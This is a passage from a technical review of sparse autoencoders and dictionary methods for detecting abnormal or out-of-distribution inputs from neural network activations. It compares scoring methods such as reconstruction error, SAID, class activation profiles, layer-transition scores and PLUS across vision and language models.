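where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of c is called a latent, and the columns of the decoder matrix W are the atoms. Bricken and colleagues had tried several classical methods first. Besides being slower, these methods worried them because a powerful search might find features that the language model itself can't read from its activations. This is less of a concern for anomaly detection, where any regularity in normal activations can be useful.

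The encoder weights don't have to equal the atoms. In the small example, the inner products of (1.2, 1.6) with the three atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. If the encoder used these as the code, all three latents would be active and the rebuilt activation would be (2.4, 3.2), twice as long as it should be. The encoder has to learn weights and offsets that suppress the first two latents. Bricken and colleagues found that when two atoms are similar, their encoder weights point farther apart than the atoms do, which helps the encoder distinguish them.

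Training goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the reference set, store its activations and shuffle them. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million texts, so that every batch covered many different texts.
2. Encode and decode a batch of activations (8,192 in their case).
3. Compute the loss ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖c‖₁ and adjust all the weights by gradient descent to reduce it.
4. Rescale every atom to length 1, and repeat from step 2 with new activations.

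They ran a million such steps on a layer with 512 coordinates and trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 atoms.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaces the L1 penalty with a top-k rule. The encoder keeps the k largest values of W_enc(z − b) and sets the others to zero, and the main loss is the reconstruction error. If k is 1 and the encoder weights equal the atoms, this encoder gives the best code for both activations in the small example. For (1.2, 1.6), it keeps only the third latent, with weight 2. For (1, −1), the inner products are 1, −1 and −0.2, so it keeps the first.

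### Latents that never fire

A latent that is never among the top k doesn't affect the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the main loss. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead when it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died, which made reconstruction substantially worse. In a detector, this could cause false alarms on rare kinds of normal input for which no working latent is left.

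They prevented most of these deaths in two ways. At the start of training, they set each latent's encoder weights parallel to its atom. They also added an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to rebuild what the live ones miss. If e = z − ẑ is the error of the main reconstruction, and ê is an approximation of e that uses only the dead latents with the largest encoder values (typically 512 of them), the full loss is

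‖z − ẑ‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖².

The second term gives dead latents a gradient toward directions that the dictionary doesn't yet cover. In an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% were dead at the end.

Bricken and colleagues used a method closer to K-SVD's. At four points in training, they replaced the atom of every dead latent with a randomly chosen activation, favoring those that the SAE reconstructed poorly. The auxiliary loss is still used, for example in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which applies it to dictionaries that span several layers. But in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), even with this loss, SAEs with a small k took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some of the sparsest never revived all of them.

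### Soft and hard sparsity

The L1 penalty discourages additional active latents but doesn't limit their number for any input. It also shrinks the weights of the latents that stay active. With λ = 0.2, the best code for (1.2, 1.6) gives the third atom a weight of 1.9 instead of 2, which leaves an error of 0.1 on an activation that the dictionary could rebuild perfectly. Gao and colleagues measured this shrinkage by keeping each input's active latents and recalculating their weights to minimize the error. The weights tended to rise in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, but not in those trained with the top-k rule. Top-k SAEs also rebuilt activations more accurately at the same sparsity, and their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

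Oh and colleagues chose the top-k rule for their detector because an SAE with an L1 penalty might weakly activate many latents on an abnormal image, which would blur the difference from normal images. This is plausible, but if normal images have concentrated codes, a diffuse code is itself a sign of an abnormal input. The top-k rule also discards some information, because it uses k latents for every input, however badly they fit. Gao and colleagues think this fixed number is probably suboptimal even for ordinary reconstruction. The better reasons to use top-k may be practical, since it avoids shrinkage and lets a designer set the sparsity directly instead of searching for the right λ.

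Limiting the number of latents doesn't make codes stable. Oh and colleagues describe consistent patterns of active latents for each ImageNet class, but their evidence comes from averages over many images. Shin and Kim compared individual images of the same class on ViT-B/16 and found that the latents active in both images made up only about 9% of those active in either. Two pictures of the same dog breed would typically share about one in six of their active latents.

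Gao and colleagues found that using many more than the k latents used in training made reconstruction worse, and that adding a second reconstruction loss with 4k latents, at one-eighth weight, fixed this. They also note that better reconstruction isn't always desirable. With enough atoms in every direction, a dictionary could rebuild any activation from a single atom, and with k close to the number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial. Either dictionary would rebuild abnormal activations just as well as normal ones, so a low error on normal inputs doesn't by itself make a good detector.

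### Atoms taken from stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary in one pass over the reference set, without training an encoder or adjusting any atoms. Their method starts with a few common activations as atoms and uses matching pursuit to rebuild each activation from the current dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, the method rescales the activation to length 1 and adds it as a new atom. A lower threshold therefore gives a larger dictionary and smaller errors.

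Each atom comes from a known token in a known text, so it already has a readable label. The procedure is also deterministic, whereas SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn quite different dictionaries. ITDA needs only about 1% of the data and training time of an SAE, but its reconstructions are less reliable. When Leask and colleagues replaced a language model's activations with reconstructions, ITDA worsened the predictions of two Pythia models about as much as an SAE did or slightly more, and those of Gemma 2 much more.

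A single abnormal input in the reference set can weaken an anomaly detector that uses ITDA, because ITDA adds an atom for exactly those activations that a detector based on reconstruction error would flag. In the small example, with a threshold of 0.5, the activation (1, −1) has a squared error of 1 and would become the atom (0.71, −0.71). The dictionary would then reconstruct (2, −2) perfectly, and the detector would not flag it. An SAE is less sensitive to one bad example because it minimizes the average error over the reference set.

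## Scoring an input by its sparse code

### Reconstruction error

The obvious anomaly score for a dictionary is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z − Wc‖². Before anyone applied this kind of score to the activations of large networks, researchers used it on surveillance video, where normal footage is plentiful and abnormal events are rare and hard to list in advance. Cong, Yuan and Liu tested their version on three benchmark collections in *Sparse Reconstruction Cost for Abnormal Event Detection* (2011). In *Online Detection of Unusual Events in Videos via Dynamic Sparse Coding* (2011), Zhao et al. kept updating the dictionary as new footage arrived so that it could follow gradual changes in what counts as normal.

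The score can miss an abnormal combination of normal parts, because the atoms represent the parts but not which of them occur together. Suppose a dictionary has three perpendicular atoms: e₁ for a road, e₂ for a sidewalk and e₃ for a car. The normal footage shows an empty road (e₁), an empty sidewalk (e₂) or a car on the road (e₁ + e₃). A car on the sidewalk is e₂ + e₃. The dictionary reconstructs it perfectly from two atoms, so its error is zero, even though the normal footage never shows a car on the sidewalk.

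Lu, Shi and Jia (2013), in *Abnormal Event Detection at 150 FPS in MATLAB*, allowed only combinations of atoms that they had learned from normal footage. Their training procedure looks for a small set of atoms that rebuilds as many training examples as possible to within a fixed error. It then removes those examples and repeats the search until none are left. If S₁ to S_K are the resulting sets, the score is the smallest error that any one of them achieves,

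minᵢ ‖z − Sᵢβᵢ‖²,

where βᵢ holds the best weights for the atoms in Sᵢ. In the example, the sets would be {e₁, e₃} and {e₂}. The car on the sidewalk has an error of 1 under both, so the detector can flag it. But {e₁, e₃} also rebuilds a car without a road, and even a road minus a car, because the weights can be negative.

Lu and colleagues applied this to small patches of video, with separate sets for each region of the frame. In 150 normal videos, an average of about 10 sets per region was enough. Checking so few sets took 0.006 seconds per frame, compared with 2 and 4.6 seconds for two earlier sparse-coding detectors on slower computers. The effect on accuracy is less clear. At a subway entrance, the method caught 57 of 66 unusual events with 4 false alarms, while one of the earlier detectors caught 60 with 5 false alarms.

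The code also contains information that the reconstruction error leaves out. *A comprehensive study of sparse codes on abnormality detection* (2016) describes a test of where the non-zero weights fall. If a dictionary consists of several smaller ones, the weights of a normal input should be concentrated in the one that reconstructs it best. Several recent detectors based on SAEs also score the code rather than the error.

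### Latents that never fired on normal inputs

The simplest such score is the number of SAE latents that are active on the new input but were never active on the reference set. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this score on a fine-tuned language model in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Its average AUROC was 73.7%, almost the same as the 74.1% of the Mahalanobis distance.

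The count works only if the SAE's training data are broader than the reference set. Latents that never activate even on the SAE's own training data may not represent anything. Johnston and colleagues used SAEs trained on the language model before it was fine-tuned, so many latents could represent things absent from the reference set.

The reference set also has to be large enough to activate the rare latents. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents that each fire on one in 10,000 normal inputs. With 1,000 reference inputs, about 90% of these latents would never have fired, and a new normal input would activate 0.9 unseen latents on average. With 100,000 reference inputs, normal inputs would almost never activate an unseen latent. The car on the sidewalk would still get a count of zero, because both of its atoms occur in normal footage.

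### Similarity to a class's mean code

For image classifiers, a detector can compare a new code with the codes of normal images from the same class. Karmacharya and colleagues call their version SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection). It works as follows:

1. Train a top-k SAE on the activations of each of four layers.
2. For each class y and layer l, average the codes of the training images to get a mean code μ_{y,l}.
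3. For a new image, take the class ŷ that the classifier predicts. In each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the image's code c_l and the mean code of that class,

s_l = (c_l · μ_{ŷ,l}) / (‖c_l‖ ‖μ_{ŷ,l}‖).

4. Average s_l over the four layers. A low average marks the image as abnormal, so the anomaly score is the negative of this average.

The cosine similarity depends on the relative sizes of the weights and not on their overall scale. If the mean code is (3, 1, 0), the code (6, 2, 0) has a similarity of 1, and the code (0, 1, 3) has a similarity of 0.1.

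A mean code doesn't record which latents occur together. If the three normal scenes in the road example are equally common and belong to one class, their mean code is (2/3, 1/3, 1/3). The car on the sidewalk has a similarity of 0.58 to this mean and the empty sidewalk has 0.41, so the detector would flag the empty sidewalk first, even though it is normal.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID with ImageNet as normal data and eight OOD collections: the five from OpenOOD, handwritten digits, small grayscale images of clothing, and medical images of COVID-19 patients. On a ViT-B/16, SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis distance, the best of seven other detectors. Most of this lead came from images that look nothing like ImageNet, such as handwritten digits, where SAID reached 98.6% and the best alternative 94.7%. On the near-OOD collections, SAID roughly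 tied with the relative Mahalanobis distance. Both scored 72.6% on SSB-hard, and SAID scored 87.3% against 87.2% on NINCO. On the five OpenOOD collections alone, SAID's average lead over the best alternative was 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 on all eight.

SAID's results on ResNet-50 were weaker. The closest competitor was ViM, which combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the activation that lies outside the main directions of variation. SAID had a better average AUROC than ViM (89.6% against 89.3%) but a worse FPR95 (30.5% against 29.3%). On SSB-hard, SAID's AUROC was 64.3%, well below the 72.5% obtained by scoring inputs with the classifier's largest raw output, which requires no fitting.

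SAID also differs from most of its competitors in using several layers, so its lead doesn't show that the dictionary helps. In Karmacharya and colleagues' tests on the vision transformer, adding SAEs from earlier layers raised SAID's AUROC on every OOD collection compared with using the final layer alone. When they gave the raw activations of the same layers to a nearest-neighbor detector, its AUROC rose even more, though SAID's was still higher overall. The relative Mahalanobis distance didn't benefit in the same way and sometimes got worse. Much of SAID's advantage may therefore come from the earlier layers, which a detector can also use without a dictionary.

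It is also unclear how much sparsity contributes to detection. In the two later layers of the vision transformer, each code had 384 active latents out of 2,048, which is half the number of coordinates in the activation. Having few active latents is supposed to make a code easier to interpret, but SAID detected abnormal images better as the number of active latents (k) increased, and its performance leveled off only beyond 448.

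### Class activation profiles

Oh and colleagues also start from the mean code of each class, which they call its class activation profile, but they compare only its largest entries. Their SAE has 7,680 latents, 128 of them active at a time, and encodes the last activation of a ViT-B/16. For the predicted class, the detector selects the 15% of latents with the highest mean activation, which is 1,152 latents. It divides the new image's activations on these latents by their sum to get proportions Pᵢ and does the same with the class profile to get Qᵢ. The anomaly score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

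Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ),

where latents with Pᵢ = 0 contribute nothing.

Suppose a class has three selected latents with proportions Q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An image with the same proportions scores 0. An image with P = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which puts most of its activation on the class's weakest latent, scores 0.82. An image that activates only the first latent has P = (1, 0, 0) and scores 0.36, so missing latents raise the score relatively little. This tolerance is necessary because an image can activate at most 128 of the 1,152 selected latents. Swapping P and Q in the formula would make the score infinite for every image.

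Oh and colleagues chose this score after examining how abnormal images activate the latents. The nature photographs that the classifier labeled "plantpot" activated the main latents of that class, but more weakly and more evenly than real plant pots did. They hardly activated the main latents of an unrelated class, "rosehip". The score measures the change in proportions but not the lower total, because dividing by the sum removes it, so an image that activated every selected latent at half the usual strength would score 0.

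The detector's average FPR95 on the five OpenOOD collections was 40.96%, compared with 43.40% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, the best of the standard detectors in the main comparison. Its average AUROC was slightly lower, at 87.3% against 87.6%. In a supplementary test, Oh and colleagues also ran the Mahalanobis distance on activations rescaled to unit length. They reported results only for each collection, but averaging those results puts this simpler detector ahead on both measures. The table also includes SAID's averages on the same collections. Both papers probably used the same network, because the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance differs between them by less than 0.3 points on every collection.

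| Detector on ViT-B/16 | Average AUROC (%) | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.2 | 44.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 87.6 | 43.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance, unit length | 88.7 | 39.5 |
| Class activation profile | 87.3 | 41.0 |
| SAID (four layers) | 88.9 | 38.8 |

On this network, a Gaussian fitted to rescaled activations from one layer detects abnormal inputs about as well as SAEs on four layers, and better than the class activation profile.

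The profile's advantage was smaller still on a Swin transformer. The paper gives conflicting averages, but its results for individual collections average to an FPR95 of 43.6%, slightly better than the 43.9% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, and an AUROC of 86.0%, slightly worse than its 86.7%. Oh and colleagues suggest that Swin's activations are less suitable because the network processes an image in local windows, which makes the class profiles less concentrated. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and a fine-tuned vision transformer, the profile did worse than ViM, with an average FPR95 of 45.4% compared with 40.2%.

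The best way to compare codes seems to depend on the rest of the detector. Cosine similarity worked best in SAID, but when Oh and colleagues used it in place of the divergence, the average FPR95 rose from 41.0% to 57.5%. Euclidean distance gave 44.8%.

### Improbable transitions between layers

A score based on pairs of latents can detect an unusual combination even when each latent is common on its own. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built such a score for language models that should answer only requests on certain topics. They used Gemma 2, a family of open language models, with an existing SAE of about 16,000 latents for each layer.

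Their detector first reduces a text to ten latents per layer. It encodes every token, averages the codes over the tokens, removes latents that fire very often on general text, and keeps the ten with the highest averages. It then counts, over the reference texts, how often latent i in one layer occurs together with latent j in the next. If C(i, j) is this count, N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j, and D is the number of latents, the estimated probability of j given i is

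p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD).

The small constant α keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. For a new text, the detector averages −log p(j | i) over the 100 pairs between each two neighboring layers, and then over the layers. If α is 1 and latent i has a total count of 1,000, including 50 with latent j, that pair contributes about 5.8. If the two had never occurred together, the pair would contribute about 9.8.

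Shaheen and Mendelson call these pairs transitions, but the counts show only that two latents were active in the same text, not that one caused the other. The score also leaves out pairs within a single layer, so it would flag the car on the sidewalk only if the unusual combination appeared across two layers.

A simpler experiment tested whether pairs contain more information than single latents. It recorded which latents, pairs or triples occurred in the normal texts, without using their probabilities, and scored a new text by how much of its content had already been recorded. The average AUROC over 12 pairings of normal and abnormal text was 84.5% with single latents, 91.6% with pairs from neighboring layers, and 91.3% with triples from three layers.

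Replacing the pair probabilities with more complex sequence models didn't help either. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, the pair probabilities had an average AUROC of 91.9%, compared with 91.0% for a recurrent neural network and 91.2% for another model with a longer memory.

For the main comparison, Shaheen and Mendelson used a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the original language model with its probability under a copy fine-tuned on the normal texts. In the far-OOD test, newsgroup posts were normal, and film reviews and sentence pairs were abnormal. In the near-OOD tests, both kinds of text came from the same collection. For AG News, one category was normal and the other three were abnormal. ROSTD and SNIPS contain requests to a digital assistant, such as to play music or book a restaurant. The table shows AUROC (%), and each of the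 first two rows is an average over four tests.

| Test | Transitions, 2B model | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B model | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups against other texts (far) | 96.3 | 99.9 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| AG News (near) | 92.0 | 76.5 | 85.3 | 75.3 |
| ROSTD (near) | 95.3 | 97.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| SNIPS (near) | 97.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |

The likelihood ratio was better on every far-OOD collection, but it requires fine-tuning the language model. The transition score had a large advantage only on AG News. It was worse with the larger model in all three near-OOD tests shown here, and with the smaller model it failed to separate the very specific requests in a fourth collection, CLINC150.

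Shaheen and Mendelson also tried the method without a dictionary, using the 32 strongest coordinates of each raw activation instead of SAE latents. With the longer-memory sequence model, this lowered the average AUROC on AG News from 91.2% to 75.3%. The result shows that SAE latents work much better than raw coordinates when the detector uses only a short list of active units. It doesn't show that a dictionary is necessary, because raw activations spread their information over many coordinates and a short list discards most of it. The study didn't test a Mahalanobis distance on the full activations, which would have been a fairer comparison.

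### Stability under a push toward the predicted class

A dictionary can also provide a direction in which to change an activation. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, did this with vision transformers that classify medical images. For each class, they took the 20 latents with the highest mean activation, added up their atoms and rescaled the sum to length 1. The resulting vector v is a direction typical of the class. For a new image with final-layer activation h and predicted class ŷ, the anomaly score is

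ℓ_ŷ(h + βv) − ℓ_ŷ(h),

where ℓ_ŷ is the network's output for class ŷ before conversion to a probability, and β sets the strength of the push. A large increase marks the image as abnormal.

This happens because the network standardizes the activation before computing its outputs, subtracting the mean of the coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation σ. An activation that already points along v hardly changes direction when the push adds more of v, and standardizing removes most of the extra length. In a simplified version that rescales vectors to length 1, with v = (1, 0) and β = 0.5, the activation (1, 0) becomes (1.5, 0), which rescales back to (1, 0). The activation (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), which rescales to (0.45, 0.89), so its component along v rises from 0 to 0.45.

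Chhetri and colleagues derived an approximation for small pushes. If the coordinates of v average zero, it simplifies to

(β/σ) [w·v − (h̃·v)(w·h̃)/d],

where h̃ is the standardized activation, w is the weight vector of the predicted class, and d is the number of coordinates. The product h̃·v measures how well the activation matches the class direction, and a better match lowers the score. But the other terms also matter. The product w·h̃ is the class's output, apart from a constant, so a more confident prediction lowers the score of any image that partly matches v. And because of the division by σ, doubling every coordinate of an activation halves its score. The score therefore mixes the match with the class direction, the classifier's confidence and the size of the activation.

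The tests used three kinds of medical image and treated some diagnoses or tissue types as abnormal. On retinal scans, the method's AUROC was 93.7%, compared with 90.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, the best alternative. On microscope images of tissue, it was 95.3%, compared with 94.7% for the best alternative and 93.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. On endoscopy images of the digestive tract, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 84.1% compared with the method's 79.6%.

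Chhetri and colleagues attribute the weak endoscopy result to a lack of data. The endoscopy classifier had 2,400 training images, while the other two had more than 60,000 each. They had already trained the endoscopy SAE on a much larger collection to compensate, but the results still varied noticeably with β and the number of latents. They didn't compare the method with a simpler class direction, such as the mean activation of the class, so their experiments don't show whether it needs a dictionary.

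### Concept labels as explanations

The Mahalanobis distance can show that an activation is unusual, but not what in the input makes it unusual. If each latent stands for a recognizable concept, a detector could list the concepts that are present in or missing from an abnormal input. This is a main argument for using SAEs even when they don't improve detection, but it depends on whether the latents' labels are correct.

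Karmacharya and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a model that processes both images and text, to label each latent. They showed it the 25 training images that activated the latent most strongly and asked for a short description of what the images had in common. They then took 200 normal images, 200 with unfamiliar subjects and 200 with changed appearances, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the labels of each image's most active latents fitted the image. The labels fitted normal images more often than either kind of abnormal image, and the gap was larger in later layers.

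The same model wrote the labels and judged them, so any systematic errors could affect both steps. It was also instructed to reject a label only if the label clearly didn't fit. More fundamentally, a label can fit an image without explaining the image's anomaly score. SAID's score depends on the whole code, and the experiment didn't measure how much the labeled latents contributed to the score.

Chhetri and colleagues showed a clinical expert groups of images that strongly activated the same latent, mixed with abnormal images that weren't identified as such. The expert found shared features in the groups, such as the opening of the appendix or a reflux of bile. The expert also picked out abnormal images and noted that they lacked these features. This is better evidence that the latents mean something to a doctor, but it comes from a single expert and has no numerical results. The researchers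 had also chosen abnormal images that hardly activated the latent, so the test doesn't show how often the explanation holds for abnormal images in general.

Oh and colleagues compared the profiles of whole classes but didn't check what individual latents represent. The cosine similarity is 0.94 between the profiles of Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies, and 0.03 between those of Shih Tzus and passenger cars. Such profiles could show which known class an abnormal image resembles, but not which of its features are unusual.

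Shaheen and Mendelson used existing text labels to examine abnormal articles that their detector had accepted. With business news as the normal category, the detector accepted a technology article about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss. The latent pairs that the researchers listed for this article had labels about acquisitions and financial reporting, which makes the error easy to understand. The labels were less helpful for a business article about Microsoft's messaging software, which the detector accepted when technology news was the normal category. Two of the listed pairs led to a latent whose label was about electron interactions and superconductivity, which are unrelated to the article.

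## Measuring density along directions chosen from a dictionary

A Gaussian detector can measure an activation along a few atoms of a dictionary instead of in every direction. Shin and Kim built such a detector, PLUS (Per-class Low-dimensional sUbspace Signal), to improve near-OOD detection. For each class, it picks 16 atoms and fits a small Gaussian to the class's activations along them. Oh and colleagues score the sparse code itself, but PLUS uses the code only to pick the atoms. PLUS is meant to supplement an existing detector, so its score is added to that detector's score.

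### From a dictionary to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Rescale the classifier's last activations to length 1, as in Mahalanobis++, and train a top-k SAE on them. Shin and Kim used 6,144 latents, 32 of them active at a time.
2. For each class c, average the codes of its training images and choose the 16 latents with the highest mean activation.
3. Replace the atoms of these latents with 16 perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same subspace. These directions are the columns of a matrix Q_c.
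4. Project the class's training activations onto the directions, u = Q_cᵀ(x − b), where x is the rescaled activation and b is the SAE's offset. Compute the mean μ_c and the covariance Σ_c of the results, and add 0.001 to each variance.
5. For a new image with predicted class c, compute u in the same way and score it by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

z = (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (u − μ_c).

The detector does not use the encoder after step 2. Two images of the same class usually share few active latents, so a covariance computed from the class's sparse codes would mostly describe zeros. The detector instead projects every image of the class onto the same 16 fixed directions, which gives each image a value along all 16.

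A covariance matrix for 16 coordinates has 136 distinct entries, which Shin and Kim estimated from at most 300 images per class. A covariance matrix for the full 768-coordinate activation of ViT-B/16 would have 295,296 distinct entries.

The 0.001 added in step 4 is large enough to matter, because activations of length 1 with 768 coordinates have an average variance of at most 1/768, or about 0.0013, per direction. It therefore works like shrinkage and keeps directions with very little variance from dominating the score.

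### Why near-OOD images can stand out

According to Shin and Kim, far-OOD images activate the main directions of their predicted class less than normal images do, while near-OOD images activate them about as strongly. A near-OOD image can still have an unusual combination of values along these directions.

In the road example, the normal scenes were an empty road, an empty sidewalk and a car on a road, and the abnormal scene was a car on a sidewalk. Reconstruction error and similarity to the mean code both missed the abnormal scene, but a covariance detects it. If the three normal scenes are equally common and form one class, each has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 2 from the class mean. The car on the sidewalk has a squared distance of about 8, because the covariance reflects that cars and sidewalks don't occur together in the normal scenes.

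Using few directions also reduces noise. If normal activations follow a Gaussian with 768 coordinates, their squared Mahalanobis distances from the mean average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. An abnormality that adds 20 to this distance is a rise of only half a standard deviation. In a 16-dimensional subspace, the average is 16 and the standard deviation 5.7, so the same 20 would be a rise of 3.5 standard deviations. Ren and colleagues found that extra dimensions mask abnormalities in this way in real activations.

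However, the subspace has to contain the abnormality. A random set of 16 directions would capture only 1/48 of it on average, which would add about 0.4 to the distance.

### Combining two scores

The squared distance z and the score s of an existing detector can have very different scales, so Shin and Kim standardize both before adding them:

S = (s − m_s)/σ_s + 0.5 (z − m_z)/σ_z.

The means m and standard deviations σ come from held-out normal images that the classifier labels correctly. An image whose existing score is one standard deviation above average and whose z is three standard deviations above average gets a combined score of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Shin and Kim fixed the weight of 0.5 in advance and used it for every detector and network, so the method needs no OOD examples.

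In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) describe averaging standardized scores as the usual way to combine detectors. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) points out that simple averaging ignores differences in the shapes of the scores' distributions. A value three standard deviations above average may be common for one score and almost impossible for another. The paper instead converts each score to a p-value, the share of normal inputs that look at least as abnormal as the one being tested, and combines the p-values.

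Using a weighted sum amounts to separating normal from abnormal inputs with a straight line in a plot of the two scores. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) shows examples in which the two scores together separate the inputs better than either score alone, and considers more flexible boundaries.

Combining scores can make detection worse if one of them is weak. Gursoy and Mansard's detector, which combines three scores, had the best average AUROC on adversarially altered images for each of the four networks they tested, but it reached only 79.1% on NINCO with ViT-B/16. One of the three scores uses the gap between the classifier's highest output and the average of the next four, and that gap alone reached 81.7%.

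### Results on seven networks

Shin and Kim added z to 18 detectors on each of seven ImageNet classifiers. The average AUROC on the two near-OOD collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, rose in all 126 cases. It also rose in every case on SSB-hard alone and in all but one on NINCO alone. In that one case, adding z to Mahalanobis++ on Wide-ResNet50-2 lowered the AUROC by 0.2 points. The 126 cases aren't independent tests, however, because all 18 detectors on a network receive the same z.

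The detectors that improved most had performed poorly to begin with. ASH, which prunes and rescales activations before the classifier computes its outputs, rose from 46.5% to 70.8% on Swin-T, still well below the 78.9% that Mahalanobis++ reaches there on its own.

Gains were smaller for detectors that already performed well. With Mahalanobis++ as the existing detector, near-OOD AUROC rose from 79.9% to 81.1% on ViT-B/16 and from 74.7% to 78.2% on ResNet-50. Average FPR95 on the near-OOD collections fell from 65.6% to 63.9% on ViT-B/16 and from 69.1% to 66.5% on ResNet-50. The combined detector therefore still accepts about two thirds of near-OOD images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

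On the three far-OOD collections, AUROC rose in 321 of 378 cases and never fell by more than 1.8 points. Most of the drops were on Textures, where half of the detectors got worse on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Close-ups of textures show no object or scene, and Shin and Kim found that these images deviate little within the subspace of their predicted class. On the transformers, z alone had an AUROC of about 74% to 78% on Textures, compared with about 89% on iNaturalist.

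For Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16, far-OOD AUROC fell from 93.3% to 92.3%, which slightly outweighed the gains and lowered the average over all five collections from 87.9% to 87.8%. Far-OOD detection was usually best at a weight of about 0.25, so a smaller weight would suit some users better. Near-OOD detection leveled off at about 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T but kept improving beyond that on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B.

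### Would any second detector help as much?

Some of the improvement could come simply from combining two detectors. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a different second score, which measures how poorly a small network predicts an image's activations in each layer from those in the previous layer. They subtracted the part of this score that the Mahalanobis++ score already predicted, then added the remainder to Mahalanobis++ with a weight of 0.3.

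Across 12 networks, with CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as normal data, adding the new score lowered FPR95 by 3.4 points on average. Adding an existing detector, the relative Mahalanobis distance, in the same way lowered it almost as much, by 3.1 points. Adding both lowered it by 5.8 points, so the two scores contained partly different information. Adding random noise raised it by 0.8 points.

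This is less certain for scores computed from the same activation. *CORE* (2026) warns that when two scores use the same full activation, a flaw in that activation can weaken both. PLUS and Mahalanobis++ both use the last activation, and the rank correlation between z and the existing scores reached 0.83.

Shin and Kim tested z's contribution by replacing it with each of six existing detectors at the same weight. On ResNet-50, z raised near-OOD AUROC by an average of 4.8 points over the 18 detectors, compared with 1.9 for the six replacements. On Wide-ResNet50-2, the gains were much closer, at 3.1 and 2.9 points. These averages overstate z's advantage because one of the six, ASH, performs close to chance on several transformers. Mahalanobis++ is a stronger alternative, but z was the better addition in 98 of 119 cases.

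They also added z to every pair made from one of the 18 detectors and one of the six. Near-OOD AUROC rose for all 714 pairs, and the average gain ranged from 1.7 to 5.1 points depending on the network. This is good evidence that z contains information the pairs lack, although adding a third existing detector might also have helped many of them.

### Dictionary atoms or principal components?

To find out where the gain comes from, Shin and Kim replaced parts of the method while keeping Mahalanobis++ as the existing detector. The table shows near-OOD AUROC (%) for different ways of choosing the 16 directions. The class components are the top principal components of each class's activations, the directions in which they vary most. The shared components are the top principal components of all classes' activations together. Every version fits a separate covariance for each class. The dictionary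 results differ from the main ones by up to 0.2 points because Shin and Kim re-estimated them.

| Network | Mahalanobis++ alone | Dictionary | Class components | Shared components | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| Swin-T | 78.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| MaxViT-T | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
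| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 71.4 |
| Average | 77.8 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 77.7 |

Randomly chosen latents hardly help, and neither do completely random directions, which also average 77.7%. The comparison is slightly unfair to random directions, because the 0.001 added to each variance affects them more. On ResNet-50, this constant is at least twice the average variance per direction, so it hides most of the differences between classes. Still, the results fit the argument that a small subspace helps only if it contains the abnormality.

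The separate covariances matter more for some networks than for others. When Shin and Kim kept the dictionary's directions but used one covariance for all classes, ResNet-50 lost almost all of its gain and fell back to 74.8%, while Swin-T kept almost three quarters of its gain and scored 80.4%. The earlier test with full class covariances showed that separate covariances also do little without a choice of directions.

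The class components match the dictionary on average and beat it on five of the seven networks. Shin and Kim prefer the dictionary because it is more consistent. It never falls more than 0.9 points below the best choice for a network, while the class components fall 1.9 points below the best choice on ResNet-18. With only seven networks, each of these two gaps depends on a single result.

They suggest that the class components do worse than the SAE on ResNet-50 because each class's directions come from its own images alone, whereas the SAE learns from all classes. But a shortage of images per class can't be the whole explanation, because the class components are 0.9 points ahead on Wide-ResNet50-2, whose activations are as long as ResNet-50's, and behind on ResNet-18, whose activations have only 512 coordinates.

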